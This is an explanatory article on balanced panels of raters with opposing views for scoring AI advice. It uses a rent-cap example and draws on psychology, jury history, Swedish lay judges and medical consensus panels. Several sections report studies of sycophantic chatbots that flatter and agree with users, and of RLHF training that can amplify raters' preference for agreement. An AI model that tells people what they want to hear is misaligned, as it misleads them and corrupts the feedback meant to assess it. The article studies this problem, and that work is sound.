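# Balanced panels of raters with opposing views for judging AI advice

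## Why raters' prior views distort judgments of AI advice

A balanced panel of raters has equal numbers of people from opposing sides of a question, who all judge the same piece of work on it. Some juries and expert panels work this way. The method matters for artificial intelligence because people now ask AI systems for advice on questions with no answer key, and the main way to measure such advice is to ask human readers what they think of it. Readers tend to think better of advice that agrees with them, and a balanced panel is one way to keep that tendency from deciding the score.

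Suppose a housing minister asks an AI adviser whether to introduce a rent cap, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. The adviser recommends the cap and the minister introduces it. Three years later, rents have risen by 4% and builders have started fewer flats than before. Whether the advice was good depends on what would have happened to rents and building over those three years without the cap, which nobody can observe. A weather forecast is easier to judge because it doesn't affect the weather. The minister's officials can compare the city with a neighbouring one that had no cap, but people can then dispute whether the two cities were alike. Even if people knew both outcomes, they would still disagree about how to weigh cheaper rent for existing tenants against fewer new flats for everyone else.

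The officials ask people to score the advice and use the scores in place of the missing answer. Each rater has a prior view, which is what they believed or favoured on the question before reading the AI's advice. Suppose a tenant who wants the cap gives the adviser's page 8 out of 10, and a landlord who opposes it gives the same page 4. Suppose both would have given 6 to a page of equal quality on a subject where they had no preference. The tenant's two extra points and the landlord's two missing points are the prior-agreement effect, the part of a rating that depends on whether the advice matches the rater's prior view rather than on its quality. In practice the officials see only the 8 and the 4, so they can't directly tell how much of each score reflects the page's quality.

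### Supporters and opponents reading the same evidence

Psychologists measured this effect long before people sought advice from chatbots. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) tested whether people with strong opinions can fairly judge evidence on whether capital punishment deters murder. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who later reran the experiment, the experimenters asked 151 Stanford undergraduates whether they supported the death penalty, whether they thought it was a deterrent, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They kept 48 students whose three answers were consistent and showed strong belief, half of them supporters and half opponents.

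Each student read two made-up research reports, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One report followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion so that neither conclusion always had the better method. For each report, the students first saw only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

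Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 for how well it had been done, and the study that found none −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3, giving even the study that agreed with them a slightly negative score. On how convincing the studies were, supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.2 points higher.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents and got much the same pattern, with gaps in rated quality of 3.24 and 2.81 points, again in opposite directions. But they reject the original paper's bolder claim that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, which came from a 1979 design with no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both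 moved towards the side the evidence favoured. Readers can evidently learn from a report and still give it a low rating. So if a landlord rates a page of AI advice 4, that doesn't show that the page failed to change the landlord's mind.

Scientific training does not remove the effect. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences in a laboratory experiment, then practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue in an experimental survey. Both groups rated research reports that agreed with their beliefs higher in quality than reports that disagreed, and among the graduate students the effect was larger when the prior belief was stronger. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 studies of how people rate otherwise identical information when it supports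 or challenges their politics, and found this bias in both liberals and conservatives.

The usual explanation, which Edwards and Smith (1996) trace to Lord and colleagues, is that people take arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise those they disagree with. If that is right, the landlord reads the page supporting the rent cap more critically than the tenant does. The landlord checks the claim about housing supply and finds that it rests on one city in the 1990s, while the tenant accepts it. The landlord's low score is then biased but still informative, because the fault is real. A tenant would find faults in a page against the cap in the same way.

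The effect of raters' prior views need not be entirely a mistake. Someone with good grounds for thinking that rent caps reduce building is right to be suspicious of advice to the contrary. But the tenant and the landlord may both claim good grounds for opposite views about the same city, and the officials can't tell from their scores which of them has the better case.

### Ratings of AI answers that agree or disagree

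Most of the recent experiments on this point concern sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them. In these experiments the chatbot adapts to each user, whereas in the minister's case panelists with different views all read the same page. In both, a person scores an answer that may or may not match a view they already held.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to the rent cap, because its 200 participants discussed policy: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants recorded their opinions, discussed all three topics with one of four versions of a chatbot, and rated it on five-point scales. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while staying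 respectful. Two had instructions to agree, one gently and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions.

Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the strongly agreeable one 4.47. They also rated the unmodified version higher than the accuracy-first one on satisfaction (4.41 to 3.76) and trust (4.26 to 3.73). In a separate test, where a user kept pressing the chatbot towards a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

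On one benchmark of opinion questions with two possible answers, the accuracy-first version sided with the user 54.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a chatbot with no tilt. People therefore marked it down for being close to even-handed, not for being contrarian. Some of the penalty may be for tone, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to agree. They also found no significant difference in ratings between the unmodified version and the two versions instructed to flatter, which suggests that the reward for agreement levels off at about the amount of agreement ordinary chatbots already show.

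The main effect also appears in larger studies. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to chatbots that challenged them, and they saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. We therefore can't correct raters' scores by asking them whether the advice was biased, because a rater like the tenant would sincerely report that the pro-cap page is fair.

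Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts instead of policy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of affirming answers about 9% higher in two studies, one with hypothetical exchanges and one with live conversations.

Professionals show the same bias, as Koehler's results suggest they would. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an article on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students read a short case, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis.

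A rater can agree with an adviser's reasons but not its recommendation, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the personal values of 121 people and let them choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but argued from a rival value, another argued from the person's own values for the opposite option, and a third matched on both. Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but rejected their option, choosing it 40% of the time. A tenant who wants the cap because renters need security might therefore think well of a page that opposes it by arguing that it would leave future renters with nowhere to live. The evidence is indirect, since the study recorded which adviser people would ask, not how good they thought the advice was,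 and inferred each person's favoured option from a questionnaire. It still gives a reason to doubt that knowing whether a rater supports the cap is enough to identify every prior view that will affect their score.

### When the ratings decide something

One reader's bias does little harm, but bias matters more when ratings decide which system a department adopts. Suppose two AI advisers compete for the contract. One recommends the rent cap in a page that deserves 6 out of 10, and the other recommends against it in a page that deserves 7. Ten tenants who all want the cap each add two points for advice they agree with and subtract two for advice they don't, so the first adviser gets 8 and the second gets 5. The weaker adviser wins because of its position on rents, and then also advises the department on planning law and homelessness. Asking a thousand such tenants instead of ten would make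 the result more consistent but no more accurate, because they all err in the same direction.

Users choosing for themselves may behave like the ten tenants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

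Serious evidence points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of thirty ranging from investing to support for public policies, and compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for whatever people were already leaning towards, but talking to it moved their choices, on average, away from those initial leanings. This is somewhat reassuring about the market, since firms may gain nothing by making their chatbots still more agreeable. It is less informative about a panel, because the sycophantic chatbot, like Naveed and Fain's flattering versions, started from a default that was already agreeable. A page telling a landlord to accept a rent cap is at the disagreeable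 end of the scale, where the penalties appeared.

Ratings also feed into training. Chatbots are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers fit a model that predicts those choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that each choice reflects the rater as well as the answer. Their own proposal, that stress shifts raters' judgments, is still a hypothesis, but they also review earlier work which found that raters tend to prefer answers matching a user's views and that training can amplify this preference. Such a bias would affect the answers given to everyone who later asks the chatbot about rent. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026),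 the default answers of four of the five models tested already won more approval from liberals than from conservatives.

### The balanced pool and its neighbours

A balanced pool, the remedy studied here, is a group of raters in which each opposing side supplies an equal share. Some writers call it a counterbalanced rater pool. For each question, the organisers sort raters into sides, in this case people who favour the cap and people who oppose it. Three other kinds of group are easy to mistake for a balanced pool, and a small invented example shows how they differ from it.

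Suppose there are two pages of advice, one for the cap and one against, and each deserves a score of 6. Raters add two points when a page matches their prior view and subtract two when it contradicts it. In the city the minister governs, 70% of residents want the cap.

| Ten raters | Who they are | Average for the page in favour | Average for the page against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 7 supporters, 3 opponents | 6.8 | 5.2 |
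| Supposedly neutral raters | 10 people who ticked "no opinion", 6 of whom lean mildly towards the cap (one point instead of two) | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Experts chosen only for competence | 1 supporter, 9 opponents | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Balanced pool | 5 supporters, 5 opponents | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The representative sample has the same majority view as the city. Its scores are a fair guide to how residents would receive each page, which a minister facing re-election may well want to know, but a poor guide to which page is better. If the same two pages were rated in a city where 70% oppose the cap, their average scores would swap places.

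Using neutral raters may reduce the distortion, since Koehler found a smaller effect where beliefs were weaker. But six of these ten raters who reported no opinion have a leaning that they did not report or had not noticed, and the organisers cannot correct for leanings they have no record of. People with truly no view on rent caps may also never have thought about housing, which would make them the least likely to notice that the page's evidence comes from a single city.

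Expert raters raise a different problem. In this example, nine out of ten economists oppose the cap, and their expertise may be the reason. If so, part of the gap between 4.4 and 7.6 reflects knowledge, and the assumption that both pages are worth 6 was wrong. A balanced panel gives the one dissenter's position as much weight as that of the other nine. This is reasonable if economists are split by ideology or professional habit, but it discards useful knowledge if the split reflects evidence. The organisers can still build a balanced panel of experts by seating five economists from each side, although they would have to approach about fifty to find five who support the cap.

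The 48 Stanford students included 24 from each side, so their ratings give a rough idea of what balancing does with real people. On how well the studies had been done, supporters rated the deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. Averaged across all the students, the deterrence study scored −0.3 and the other study −0.95. A gap of 0.65 remains because supporters favored their side's study more strongly than opponents favored theirs, though with so few students a difference of that size could also be chance.

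## How juries, courts and expert panels have balanced opposing views

Lord and colleagues recruited equal numbers of supporters and opponents to compare them. Courts, governments and medical researchers have put people from opposing sides into one group, usually to reach a decision that neither side could dismiss as the other's work. They mostly balanced nationality, party or profession, which are easy to check, and hoped that this would balance opinions too.

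### Juries of six foreigners and six locals

For about five centuries, a foreigner in an English court could ask for a jury in which half the members were foreigners. Lawyers called this a jury *de medietate linguae*, or "of the half-tongue". *Fenians, Foreigners and Jury Trials in Ireland, 1865-70* (Howlin, 2010) traces the practice to medieval disputes between Christians and Jews. A royal charter of 1190 required anyone bringing a quarrel between a Christian and a man called Ysaac, or his family, to have one Christian and one Jewish witness. About ten years later, someone in Lincoln gave the king a riding horse and a sparrowhawk in exchange for a jury of twelve Jews and twelve Christians.

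Howlin thinks the Crown's first concern in allowing mixed juries was money, though some legal historians see them as a way of treating minorities fairly. The king taxed Jewish moneylenders heavily, so he lost money if hostile Christian jurors took property away from them. After the Crown expelled the Jews in 1290, it relied on European merchants instead. In 1353 Parliament gave these merchants a jury of foreigners for disputes between two foreigners and a jury of half foreigners and half locals for disputes between a foreigner and a local. Disputes between two locals went to a jury of locals. A year later Parliament extended the mixed jury to all foreigners, even in cases where the king was a party. A law of 1414 then kept foreigners off juries because they could not own land. Many merchants stopped coming to England, and Parliament restored the right to a mixed jury in 1429.

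The local sheriff chose both the foreign and the local jurors, and the prosecution and defence could object to individual jurors. In 1865 a court in Cork used a mixed jury to try John McCafferty, an American veteran of the Confederate army who had come to Ireland to join an armed rebellion. The sheriff returned after about an hour with the names of twelve foreigners, nearly all businessmen with premises near the courthouse. One, a French hatter, asked to be excused because his English was poor. A judge replied that imperfect English was to be expected of foreign jurors, and the hatter conceded that he spoke it well enough to run his shop.

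The other five foreigners who served were a professor of modern languages, a glove-maker, a watchmaker, a corn merchant who was vice-consul for Greece, and an Italian businessman who represented Haiti, Chile and Honduras. None appears to have been American. The law no longer required jurors from the defendant's own country, and a legal manual of 1719 stated that any foreigners could serve. The Attorney General told the jury that the foreigners could have no prejudice either way. They were outsiders to the quarrel between Britain and the Irish nationalists, so they resemble the supposedly neutral raters in the rent-cap example more than raters chosen to represent one side.

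Constable (1989), in *The Jury 'de Medietate Linguae'*, found that courts' definition of a foreigner changed over time. Maria Manning, born in Switzerland, lost her claim to a mixed jury in 1849 because marriage to an Englishman had made her British. John Warren, a naturalised American, lost his in 1867 because he had been born in Cork and the judge held that nobody could stop being a British subject.

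The reported trials are too few and too different to show whether mixed juries reached different verdicts. The judges in Cork ordered an acquittal on a point of law before the jurors could deliberate. An ordinary jury convicted McCafferty of treason two years later, but the charge and evidence were different. Some defendants preferred a jury without foreigners. Simon Bernard, a French refugee accused in 1858 of helping with a bomb attack on Napoleon III, turned down a mixed jury, and twelve Englishmen acquitted him. Since English juries had to be unanimous, one sympathetic juror could already block a conviction. Having six foreigners on the jury presumably made it less likely that such a juror would give in.

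British colonies adapted the mixed jury, often to protect Europeans. From 1829, Malta tried its most serious cases before three Maltese and three British jurors under a foreman. From 1935, a non-native defendant on a capital charge in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, could have up to four non-native jurors out of seven. In several Malay states, Europeans could demand a jury with a majority of their own race. Equal numbers on a jury therefore don't prove that a court treats both sides equally, because those in power choose which groups to balance and who may ask for a mixed jury.

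American courts disagreed about whether the right to a mixed jury had survived independence. A Philadelphia court upheld it in 1783 for four Italians accused of murder, according to OpenJurist's *Respublica v. Mesca*, while a court in Washington refused a mixed jury in *United States v. McMahon* in 1835. In Virginia in 1841, a court summoned six Englishmen as jurors for an Englishman's trial, but only three came, and the judge filled the other places with bystanders. The defendant won his appeal because this was not a true mixed jury. Officials seeking economists who support the rent cap could also have trouble finding enough of them.

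In 1870 Parliament abolished foreigners' right to a mixed jury, so they were tried in the same way as natural-born subjects. In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution gives no right to a mixed jury either.

### A fair pool but not a balanced jury

American courts now protect the makeup of the jury pool but leave the choice of the final twelve largely to chance and the lawyers. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), a case about a system that left out nearly all women, the Supreme Court ruled that the pool must be a fair cross-section of the community but that the jury itself need not mirror the community. A defendant can therefore object if officials systematically keep a distinctive group off the list, but not because the twelve jurors happen to be all men. Prosecutors also may not remove jurors because of their race, but Howlin notes that a defendant has no right to jurors of his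 own race.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected something close to a balanced panel. The trial judge had removed jurors who said they could never vote for a death sentence, and McCree, the defendant, argued that this left a jury inclined to convict. The Court accepted, for the sake of argument, that such juries convict somewhat more often, but it let the conviction stand. It held that a jury is impartial if each member is willing to apply the law to the facts, whatever mix of opinions the members hold. In a 1936 decision, summarised by Justia, it had already called impartiality "a state of mind". The Court also thought balancing was impractical because a judge would have to seat the right numbers of Democrats and Republicans, young and old, manual workers and executives.

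The argument about impartial individuals is weaker for people who rate AI advice. Raters usually take no oath, and no judge questions them. Koehler's scientists were presumably willing to judge evidence on its merits, yet they gave higher marks to research they agreed with. If nearly everyone has some such tendency, the mix of raters affects the score even when each rater is honest. The practical argument applies fully to raters, because people who agree about rent caps may disagree about planning, taxes or the role of the state.

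The mix of opinions also matters because of how juries reach agreement. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, about two-thirds of them mock juries. They list the mix of attitudes on a jury among the factors that consistently affect its decisions. They also describe interviews with jurors from 225 real trials, where the verdict most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the final verdict more than 90% of the time. A jury that starts six to six has no majority, so its verdict depends on who changes their mind.

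### Party members as lay judges in Gothenburg

Real juries are hard to study because lawyers remove some jurors before the trial, so juries differ in ways researchers can't see. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) avoids this problem by studying the district court in Gothenburg, Sweden, where a professional judge decides serious criminal cases with three lay judges, ordinary citizens who serve for four years. Political parties nominate the lay judges and local councils appoint them, and each party's share of the pool matches its local representation.

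Court staff divide the lay judges into groups of three and try to mix parties, ages and sexes within each group. This isn't always possible, because the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates supply 32% and 29% of the pool. The staff then go down the list and send each group to the next courtroom, without regard to the case, except that they try to give murder and rape cases to people with some experience. Lay judges learn which case they have only when they arrive. The three lay judges and the professional judge have equal votes, and a majority is enough to convict.

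Anwar and colleagues collected 956 cases of violent or threatening offences from 2009 to 2012, with 1,152 defendants. To check that lay judges were assigned to cases almost at random, they ran 40 tests for links between the judges' characteristics and those of the cases. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The researchers then compared groups of lay judges that included a member of the far-left Vänster party or the far-right, anti-immigration Sweden Democrats with groups that did not, leaving out defendants who had fully admitted guilt.

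| Party with at least one lay judge in the group | Type of case | Change in the share of charges ending in conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Vänster | Female victim | Up about 14 percentage points |
| Vänster | Male victim | No significant change |
| Sweden Democrats | Defendant with an Arabic name | Up 17 points |
| Sweden Democrats | Defendant with a non-Arabic name | No significant change |
| Sweden Democrats | Defendant under 21 | Up 16 points |

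In surveys, Vänster's supporters were 15 points less likely than Social Democrats to favour harsher prison sentences, yet its lay judges made convictions more likely when the victim was a woman. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the party's feminism. Lay judges from the Sweden Democrats, whose supporters want harsher sentences, had no significant effect on convictions overall. A person's general political position may therefore be a poor guide to their view in a particular case, so the officials could be wrong to assume that every left-wing rater favours the rent cap.

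Both parties' effects also made conviction more likely. If the effects add up, a group with one member from each party would be especially likely to convict a man with an Arabic name accused of attacking a woman. The group would look balanced between left and right, but both extremes would err in the same direction. Anwar and colleagues could not test this properly because only 20 defendants faced a group with members from both parties. Their study gives strong evidence that members' politics affect verdicts, but very little evidence about what happens when opposing extremes sit together.

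The lay judges also influenced one another. In cases with a female victim, the same lay judge voted to convict on a share of charges 13 percentage points higher when sitting with a Vänster member than when sitting with more moderate colleagues. Social Democrats were influenced more than members of the centre-right parties, and the least experienced lay judges tended to be influenced most.

A panel member might vote with a colleague because the colleague has persuaded them, or because dissenting from a settled verdict is pointless. To separate the two, Anwar and colleagues estimated how each lay judge would have voted alone and used the estimates to simulate verdicts in which members did not influence each other. In cases with a female victim, having a Vänster member changed the chance of conviction by 14.2 percentage points in the real data and 11.6 in the simulation. By this estimate, about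 18% of the effect came from persuading colleagues whose votes decided the case, and the rest from the member's own vote. For Sweden Democrats in cases with an Arabic-named defendant, the effect was 23.0 points in the real data and 21.7 in the simulation, so persuasion accounted for less than 6% of it.

In the simulation, at least one member dissented from the verdict in about 20% of cases, compared with 4% of real cases. If the simulation is right, the court's records omit about four in five of the disagreements that would have appeared had members voted separately, because discussion or politeness removed them before the vote.

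### Judges appointed by opposing parties

US federal appeals provide another natural experiment, because courts usually assign cases to three-judge panels more or less at random. Some panels have three judges appointed by Democratic presidents, some have three appointed by Republican presidents, and the rest are mixed. Nobody tries to balance the panels, and three judges can't be split evenly between the parties. The majority decides, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent.

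Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006), in *Are Judges Political?*, compared judges' votes in areas such as sex discrimination, affirmative action and environmental regulation. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal outcome more often than Republican appointees did. Judges voted more moderately than usual when both of their colleagues on the panel were from the other party, and more in line with their own party when both were from the same party. On abortion and the death penalty, judges voted along party lines regardless of their colleagues, which suggests that colleagues have less influence where convictions are strongest.

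Researchers have proposed several reasons for these shifts. The other party's appointee may raise arguments that two like-minded colleagues would have missed, or may threaten to expose a ruling that ignores the law. Or judges may dislike disagreeing, since a dissent makes extra work for its writer and whoever must reply. Anwar and colleagues cite a reanalysis of more than ten earlier studies, which concluded that the pattern fits a strong habit of seeking consensus. If that habit is the main reason, mixed panels may look more moderate than their members are.

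### Advisory committees and medical panels

US government agencies rely on hundreds of outside committees for advice on subjects from food safety to nuclear waste. In the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, Congress required the membership of these committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The agency usually picks the members and does not have to follow their advice. Congress did not define "point of view" or specify how many members should represent each one.

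The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined how nine departments and agencies applied the requirement for balanced advisory committees in *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004). It found that the agencies had too little guidance on what to ask candidates about their views, so they could not be sure that their committees were balanced. Some agencies also appointed experts as "representatives" of an outside interest, which exempted them from the conflict-of-interest checks for independent experts, even though the agencies wanted the experts' own judgement. The auditors recommended inviting public nominations, reviewing candidates' relevant views and interests, and holding structured interviews before appointment.

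Courts have struggled to enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be fairly balanced. In 1989 consumer groups argued before a federal appeals court that a committee on bacteria in food broke this rule because it had no consumer representatives. The groups lost, but the three judges disagreed. One thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought it was not, and one thought the Act gave courts no standard for deciding.

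The evidence from medicine is better, because researchers have put the same questions to panels with different members. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for deciding when a treatment is worth its risks. Organisers choose a panel, often nine clinicians, and send them a review of the evidence and a long list of patient types. Each panelist privately rates the treatment for each type from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). The panel then meets, sees the spread of its ratings, discusses the differences and rates again in private, with no requirement to agree. The organisers take the median rating and record a disagreement if, in a panel of nine, at least three people rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

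Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995), in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, compared two panels that used this method to rate spinal manipulation for low back pain. A panel of only chiropractors judged the treatment appropriate for more types of patient than a panel drawn from several professions. Kahan, Park and colleagues (1996) found a similar pattern among doctors on panels for several procedures. Doctors who performed a procedure rated it most favourably, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

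Neither comparison shows which group was right. As with the economists who oppose the rent cap, the specialists' ratings may reflect bias or better knowledge, and having equal numbers from each group on the panel doesn't show which. The choice of members can matter a great deal when the organisers use the middle rating. If five surgeons rate an operation 8 and four family doctors rate it 4, the panel's rating is 8. If one surgeon is replaced by a family doctor who also rates it 4, the panel's rating falls to 4.

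### Scores instead of verdicts

The medical panels come closest to what the housing minister's officials need, because their members give scores and can go on disagreeing. Jurors hear both sides' cases, including the replies, and talk to one another until they reach a verdict or give up. The people who rate the adviser's page usually work alone and score what they read, which may be only an argument for the cap. A landlord on the panel can give his own score without the others having to persuade him or being able to outvote him.

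Raters who work alone are under less pressure to agree. If the officials let tenants and landlords discuss the page before scoring it, a timid landlord might raise his score to match the others, much as Gothenburg's lay judges may have changed their votes. The officials could then mistake politeness for agreement that the page is good. But raters who work alone never hear the other side's objections, so a tenant might not learn that the page's evidence comes from one city. The medical method deals with both problems by collecting private scores before and after a discussion, so that the organisers can see how much the scores changed. Researchers have also compared voting with discussion among people who judge AI debates.

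Random assignment carries over most easily. By randomly assigning pages for and against the cap to tenants and landlords, the officials can measure how much each side favours its own position, as Anwar and colleagues did with parties and cases. This is easier for the officials, since a rater can score dozens of pages in an afternoon, while a court can't repeat a trial. The duty to agree does not carry over, so the officials need another way to combine the two sides' scores into one result.

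Developers who train software to detect abusive comments usually ask several people to label each comment and keep the majority's answer, which discards the minority's view. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea of a jury instead. In *Jury Learning*, they trained a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. The developer decides the jury's makeup, for example six men and six women. The system draws labellers who fit that description, predicts their answers, and repeats the draw many times to find the typical result. When practitioners chose their own juries with the system, the outcome changed for 14% of comments.

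These jurors never meet, and most never read the comment, because the software predicts their judgments from earlier labels. The method therefore needs enough past labels from each kind of person. The developer has as much power over the result as the Cork sheriff had over his list, but the method, unlike a majority label, makes the choice of jurors visible.

Later work has used both predicted and real raters. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted the ratings of the people a text might offend, so that a larger group it doesn't target can't outvote them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had more than a hundred Americans of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups rate the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed tests in which a chosen jury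 scores an AI system's answers and the developer discloses how the scores are combined. These projects mostly describe raters by characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, which are a poor guide to whether someone wants a rent cap.

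## Deciding who counts as opposed and measuring it

The officials can't recruit equal numbers from each side until they know where people stand on the rent cap. They could ask people which party they vote for, whether they want the cap, what they expect it to do, or which of its effects matter most to them. The same person can fall on different sides depending on which question the officials ask.

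### Party, policy, facts and values

Party or general ideology is the cheapest measure, because survey companies often already have it on file. The officials would count left-wing voters as supporters of the cap and right-wing voters as opponents. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* used such labels only to recruit raters, and sorted them by their answer to a two-option question on each issue.

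A question about the policy itself is more direct, but its wording determines who counts as opposed. Some landlords would accept a limit on rent rises for sitting tenants but reject one that also covers new lettings. They would count as supporters if the officials asked about "limiting rent rises" and as opponents if the officials described the minister's full proposal, which covers both. The question should therefore describe the same policy as the advice that raters will read.

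The officials could instead ask how likely a factual claim is to be true, as some experiments on debates between AI systems do. "Rents would fall" is too vague, because rents might rise by 4% with the cap and by 9% without it, and it is unclear whether that counts as a fall. A usable version is "rents in the city will be lower in three years with the cap than without it". The officials would need a separate question about whether the cap would slow building, since a person can believe one claim and doubt the other.

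To measure raters' values, the officials could ask them to divide 100 points between cheaper rent for existing tenants and new flats for people still looking. The points are hard to compare unless raters have the same rent savings and number of flats in mind, so it might be better to ask how many fewer new flats a year they would accept to save the average tenant £50 a month.

Three invented raters show how these measures come apart.

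| | Teacher | Surveyor | Pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Left | Left | Right |
| Chance that the cap lowers rents | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the cap slows building | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| Weight on cheaper rent | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Weight on new flats | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Position on the cap | For | Against | For |

Suppose each rater multiplies the weight they give cheaper rent by the chance of getting it, then subtracts the weight they give new flats multiplied by the chance of losing them. The teacher gets 80 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.85 = 55 and supports the cap. The surveyor gets 30 × 0.9 − 70 × 0.85 = −32.5 and opposes it. The pensioner gets 30 × 0.9 − 70 × 0.2 = 13 and supports it. Few people do this calculation, but it shows how a position on a policy can combine beliefs and values.

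The teacher and the surveyor vote for the same party and agree about the facts, but they disagree about the cap because they have different values. The surveyor and the pensioner have the same values but disagree about the cap because they expect builders to behave differently. If the officials sort people by party, the teacher is on the same side as the surveyor, but if they sort by position on the cap, the teacher is on the same side as the pensioner.

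When the adviser's page recommends for or against the cap, raters' position on the policy is the natural measure of opposition, because the recommendation is what they are most likely to welcome or resent. This measure misses some disagreements. If a page defends the cap by arguing that building would not slow, the pensioner will find it sensible, while the teacher will like its conclusion but doubt its argument. If a page only forecasts the effect on building, without a recommendation, the officials should sort raters by how likely they think that effect is.

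### How strongly a rater holds a view

Even with equal numbers on each side, one side may hold much stronger views. Koehler's results with students suggest that side would show a larger prior-agreement effect. For example, if five supporters have campaigned for the cap and five opponents mildly dislike it, the supporters might add two points to the rating of a page in favour while the opponents take off only half a point.

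For factual claims, the officials can compare strength using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% gives odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability that building slows | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
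| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |

Raters at 90% and 10% are equally far from even odds, in opposite directions. Raters at 90% and 40% are also on opposite sides, but measured in log-odds, the believer is more than five times as far from even odds as the doubter. Their average log-odds is 0.90, or a probability of 71%, so the pair still leans clearly towards believing that building would slow. The officials would need five or six people at 40% to offset one at 90%.

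Distance on the log-odds scale measures an amount of evidence. A finding that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 2.20 to a rational person's log-odds, which moves them from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%. Percentages understate how far apart people near certainty are. Moving from 90% to 99% takes more evidence than moving from 50% to 90%, though it is only nine percentage points.

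Log-odds help the officials match raters, but don't predict scores. A person at 99% has about twice the log-odds of a person at 90%, but won't necessarily mark down a page twice as harshly, and may have written 99% just to mean "very sure". Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the officials would have to treat them as, say, 1% and 99%.

Even odds may also be the wrong point to measure opposition from. Suppose the adviser's page gives a 70% chance that building slows. In log-odds, a rater at 90% is 1.35 above the page and a rater at 40% is 1.25 below it, so they disagree with the page by about the same amount. A rater at 10%, who is as far from even odds as the rater at 90%, is 3.04 below the page. The officials should therefore choose between balancing raters' opinions about the claim and balancing their disagreement with the page. Matching raters around even odds is simpler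 when they will read many pages that give different figures.

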